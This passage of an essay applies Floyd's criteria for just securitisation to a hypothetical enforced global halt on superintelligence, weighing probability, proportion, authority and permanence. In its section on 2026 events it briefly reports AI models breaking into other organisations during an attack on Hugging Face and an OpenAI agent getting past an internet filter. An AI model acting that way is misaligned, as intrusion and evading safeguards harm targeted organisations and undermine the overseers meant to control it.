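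The first criterion depends on what counts as a sufficiently high probability. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, at between 10 and 25 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. People who trust this kind of multiplication will accept a lower threshold than those who think the percentages are guesses. Rataj criticises Floyd's theory for underrating this uncertainty, because states often misjudge what their rivals can do and intend. The problem is worse with superintelligence, which does not exist yet. An analyst should therefore state the probability she assumes before giving a verdict.

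A halt to AI development would benefit whichever country is ahead, because it would preserve that country's lead. One way to test whether the leading country is sincere in calling for a halt is to see whether it would let inspectors into its own military data centres. If it refused, we would have good reason to doubt that it was acting for humanity.

The proportion criterion can give different results for different parts of the treaty. Sanctions would cost money and delay some useful inventions, but bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The halt might therefore be justified if it is enforced by sanctions but not by air strikes. Supporters also can't count side benefits, such as jobs saved from automation, because Floyd counts only protection from the named threat as a benefit.

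The last criterion is that an action must have a better chance of success than the milder options. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that this would condemn hopeless resistance, such as the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Floyd replied that the chance only has to be better, so a halt with a 20 per cent chance of success could pass if every milder option had only 10. But a low chance also reduces the expected good, which makes the proportion criterion harder to meet. The halt's chances depend partly on hardware. At present, training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that are hard to hide. If developers learn to train such models with far fewer chips, inspectors could miss the training, and a halt that only careful countries obeyed might be worse than none.

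Two people can therefore apply Floyd's criteria honestly and still disagree about the halt because they disagree about the technology. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and doubts that anyone could control it has a strong case that a halt is permissible, while those who think superintelligence is decades away, or that ordinary testing will catch the problems, should reject a halt.

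#### Permitted or required?

Meeting the five conditions makes emergency measures permissible but not obligatory. In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that they become obligatory only after governments have tried less harmful options at least once without success. Trying these options gives better evidence than predicting their results, and it may reduce the threat enough to make emergency measures unnecessary. She makes an exception when there is plainly no time to try them, as when missiles are already on their way.

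This rule fits superintelligence badly. If the pessimists are right, the first clear failure of the milder measures could be the catastrophe, leaving nobody to learn from it. Floyd does accept that actors occasionally have enough evidence without a trial, and that modelling can sometimes replace one. Pessimists would still have to produce that evidence, and experiments on weaker systems may not show how a stronger one would behave.

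The criminologist Ian Loader doubts anybody would use such a test in an emergency. Weighing evidence takes time, which people who declare emergencies say they don't have. Floyd answers that even in March 2020, a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with symptoms should stay at home and the legal lockdown. Her answer works better for AI than for most emergencies, because the public argument about a halt has gone on for years.

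### The case for treating humanity's survival as a security matter

Nathan Sears, who in his thesis blamed great-power rivalry for most failures to protect humanity, had already proposed a remedy in *Existential security* (2020). He argues that people have created a growing number of threats to their own civilisation and survival, and that these need their own security framework. He thinks treating them as matters of national security could make them worse. His alternative makes humankind the thing to protect. According to a summary of the framework, states and global institutions would rely on mutual restraint and resilience, and would plan for future generations as well as the present one.

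His strongest argument is the one about national security, because the alternative may not be ordinary politics. American officials invoked national security when they cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and many of them describe AI as a race with China. If governments are going to treat AI as a security matter anyway, it is better that they do so within a framework of shared restraint than one of competition.

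People who want emergency treatment also say that ordinary politics is too slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. If AI is now helping to build its successors, as Amodei says, another five years could bring a much larger change.

That is a good argument for acting faster, but fast action need not break any rules. Roe points out that a legislature can adopt a harsh measure after a slow debate. Conversely, aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft within days, using powers that lawmakers gave them well in advance. Governments could prepare similar powers for AI, with limits and a right of appeal, while there is still time to debate them.

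#### Is a "constructed" threat real?

Securitisation theorists often say that speakers construct threats. Critics object that this avoids the most important question, which is whether the threat is real. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argues that humanity's new capacity to destroy itself is a radical change in the material world, so the danger is more than what people say about it. Floyd also argues that only a real threat can morally justify breaking rules.

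Loader adds that scholars who study public alarm tend to assume it is exaggerated, usually without showing that the danger is small. This criticism is fair when it is aimed at anyone who uses "constructed" to mean "imaginary". But the word can also mean that people chose to treat a danger as a security matter when they could have handled it another way. The lockdown was constructed in this sense, even though the virus killed people.

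### Who decides for humanity?

Olaf Corry, who described the risk-based grammar, and Tom Hobson replied to Sears in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023). They credit him with bringing a theory of security into a field that had mostly taken the concept of security for granted, but they object to three steps in his argument.

- He makes humanity the thing to protect. In the past, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation often excluded others as "savages". Speaking of one humanity also hides the fact that some groups create far more danger than others, and that some are more exposed to it.
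- He treats risks as if they were threats. A threat is specific, but almost anything can be a condition that makes future harm possible, so security measures could spread without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 discussion of how constant worldwide surveillance might stop people from using devastating technologies.
- He assumes that the logic of national security will work for the whole planet. That logic developed around sovereign states, and somebody would have to play the sovereign's part.

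Hobson and Corry fear that the result would be rule by "a global security elite" drawn from the countries that are already powerful. Under the imagined treaty, this elite would be the officials who set the limit on training, choose the inspectors and decide when to attack. A country with no large AI companies might have no say in these decisions, though its people would bear the consequences of a war.

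Floyd's criteria leave out the just war requirement of a legitimate authority, partly because she wants groups other than states to be able to securitise. She thinks her rules about sincerity and worthy referent objects already prevent people from declaring emergencies for their own benefit. But a sincere committee of five governments could still impose a halt that most of the world had rejected. A measure that binds everybody should therefore have a separate criterion for who may decide on it.

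The objection does not show that a halt would be wrong, and Hobson and Corry present much of it as questions. It also applies to the companies because, if the risk is real, a handful of executives and investors are already taking it on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Refusing to give anybody emergency powers would leave the decision with those executives and investors.

### Are the arguments about extinction any good?

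Bareis and colleagues examined the research literature behind the warnings. In September 2024, they searched two academic databases for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, then narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two reviewers read each paper for unstated assumptions.

Bareis and colleagues found that authors often present AI as a rival to humans and infer general ability from success at games or benchmarks. Many connect loss of control with machine consciousness, usually without explaining how a machine would become conscious. Some attach precise numbers to events that nobody knows how to predict. For example, one paper suggests that progress in language agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look more precise than it is.

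Their most striking result is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, electricity, investment and politics on which AI depends. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and diminishing returns to research make an intelligence explosion unlikely.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible possibilities that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that many published arguments are poor. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and they say that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios. People could also lose control of a system that isn't conscious. Their search included phrases such as "rogue AI", which may have favoured speculative papers. Much technical research on AI also appears at conferences or online but not in the journals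 they covered. They acknowledge that their databases do not contain every view.

The missing discussion of infrastructure matters for both sides. If progress depends on scarce chips and enormous amounts of electricity, superintelligence may arrive later than the papers warning of an emergency assume, which weakens their case. But that dependence also makes an enforced halt more practical, because inspectors can check chips and electricity use.

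Bareis and colleagues also worry that dramatic visions of the future distract from present harms. Experiments have found little sign of this in individuals, but parliaments and regulators have less attention to spare.

### What the events of 2026 add

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best new evidence for stronger measures. It is relevant to Floyd's first criterion because it bears on whether developers can control their systems. The September incident in which an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter is relevant to the fifth, because it suggests that companies' own precautions are not yet reliable.

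On the other hand, the attack did little damage, and Anthropic found no evidence that its own models had goals beyond their assigned tasks when they broke into other organisations. The break-ins look more like a failure of supervision than models pursuing their own goals, though a system can do great harm while carrying out its assigned task. Both companies also paused some of their work without any emergency law, which is modest evidence that milder measures can work.

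The Pentagon used a security power against Anthropic after the company refused its terms. The courts disagree about whether this was legal, but it is close to what Wæver feared from emergency powers.

The talks between the United States and China are relevant to whether a halt could work, because enforcing one would require far more intrusive checks than the two governments have discussed in public.

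This evidence makes loss of control more plausible than it was in 2023, although none of it is about superintelligence. It gives much less reason to think an enforced halt would succeed. For now, it supports preparing for a halt more strongly than imposing one. Methods for inspecting data centres and verifying limits on training would make a halt more likely to succeed, and would be useful even if the danger proved small.

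### Precaution that never ends

This kind of preparation is part of risk-based securitisation, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend over threat-based language. They argue that talk of threats lets governments bypass normal procedures, diverts money from other priorities and makes rival countries harder to work with. With a risk-based approach, governments can take the danger seriously without keeping everyone alarmed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would like AI to eventually become part of conventional policy, as aviation safety is.

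This advice is sensible, but it does not follow from their word counts from 25 American texts. It rests mainly on earlier scholarship about what each kind of language does. They also admit that the advice requires trust between governments, which is scarce, and that managing risks has a drawback, because people may come to see insecurity as permanent and start monitoring their own behaviour.

Fiona de Londras, a law professor who also replied to Floyd, describes counter-terrorism measures that began in an emergency and became permanent. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to suppress the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required passenger data from airlines and databases of fingerprints and other biometric information. Most of these measures had no end date. The committees that oversee them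 have temporary mandates, which the Council always renews. De Londras concludes that the system is too permanent to be an emergency, but that it isn't ordinary politics either, because national parliaments can hardly refuse it.

Floyd concedes that her theory cannot be used to judge such a system, since it covers only exceptional measures. A government could therefore avoid her test by calling its measures precautions. Roe thinks that managing a danger is usually harmless enough to need no special justification, and compares it to installing a burglar alarm at home. That comparison suits minor precautions, such as locking a door, better than it suits a worldwide database.

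Controls on AI could develop in the same way. A government might begin by registering the few data centres able to train the most powerful models. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, officials would have good reasons to lower the threshold for registration, and after some years the register might include universities and small firms. No single step would look like an emergency, so there might never be a vote on the expansion as a whole. Secrecy would make this worse. The arrangement that ended the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 already binds one company in ways that other developers cannot read as a general rule.

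The imagined halt has a more severe version of the same weakness. Floyd says that emergency measures must stop once the threat is gone, but the knowledge of how to build superintelligence would remain. Also, neither the treaty nor the prohibition proposed in October 2025 specifies who would decide when scientists broadly agreed.

A security measure can be permanent and still be justified, as aircraft inspections are. Passengers accept inspections partly because the rules are public, airlines can challenge them in court and investigators publish what they learn from accidents. Floyd suggests that a theory for this kind of security should give more weight to fair procedure and consent. For AI, that could mean publishing the thresholds, letting courts review individual decisions and requiring a vote before officials extend the rules to new groups. A renewal date would help only if officials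 had to produce fresh evidence of the danger, since the Security Council's committees have renewal dates too.
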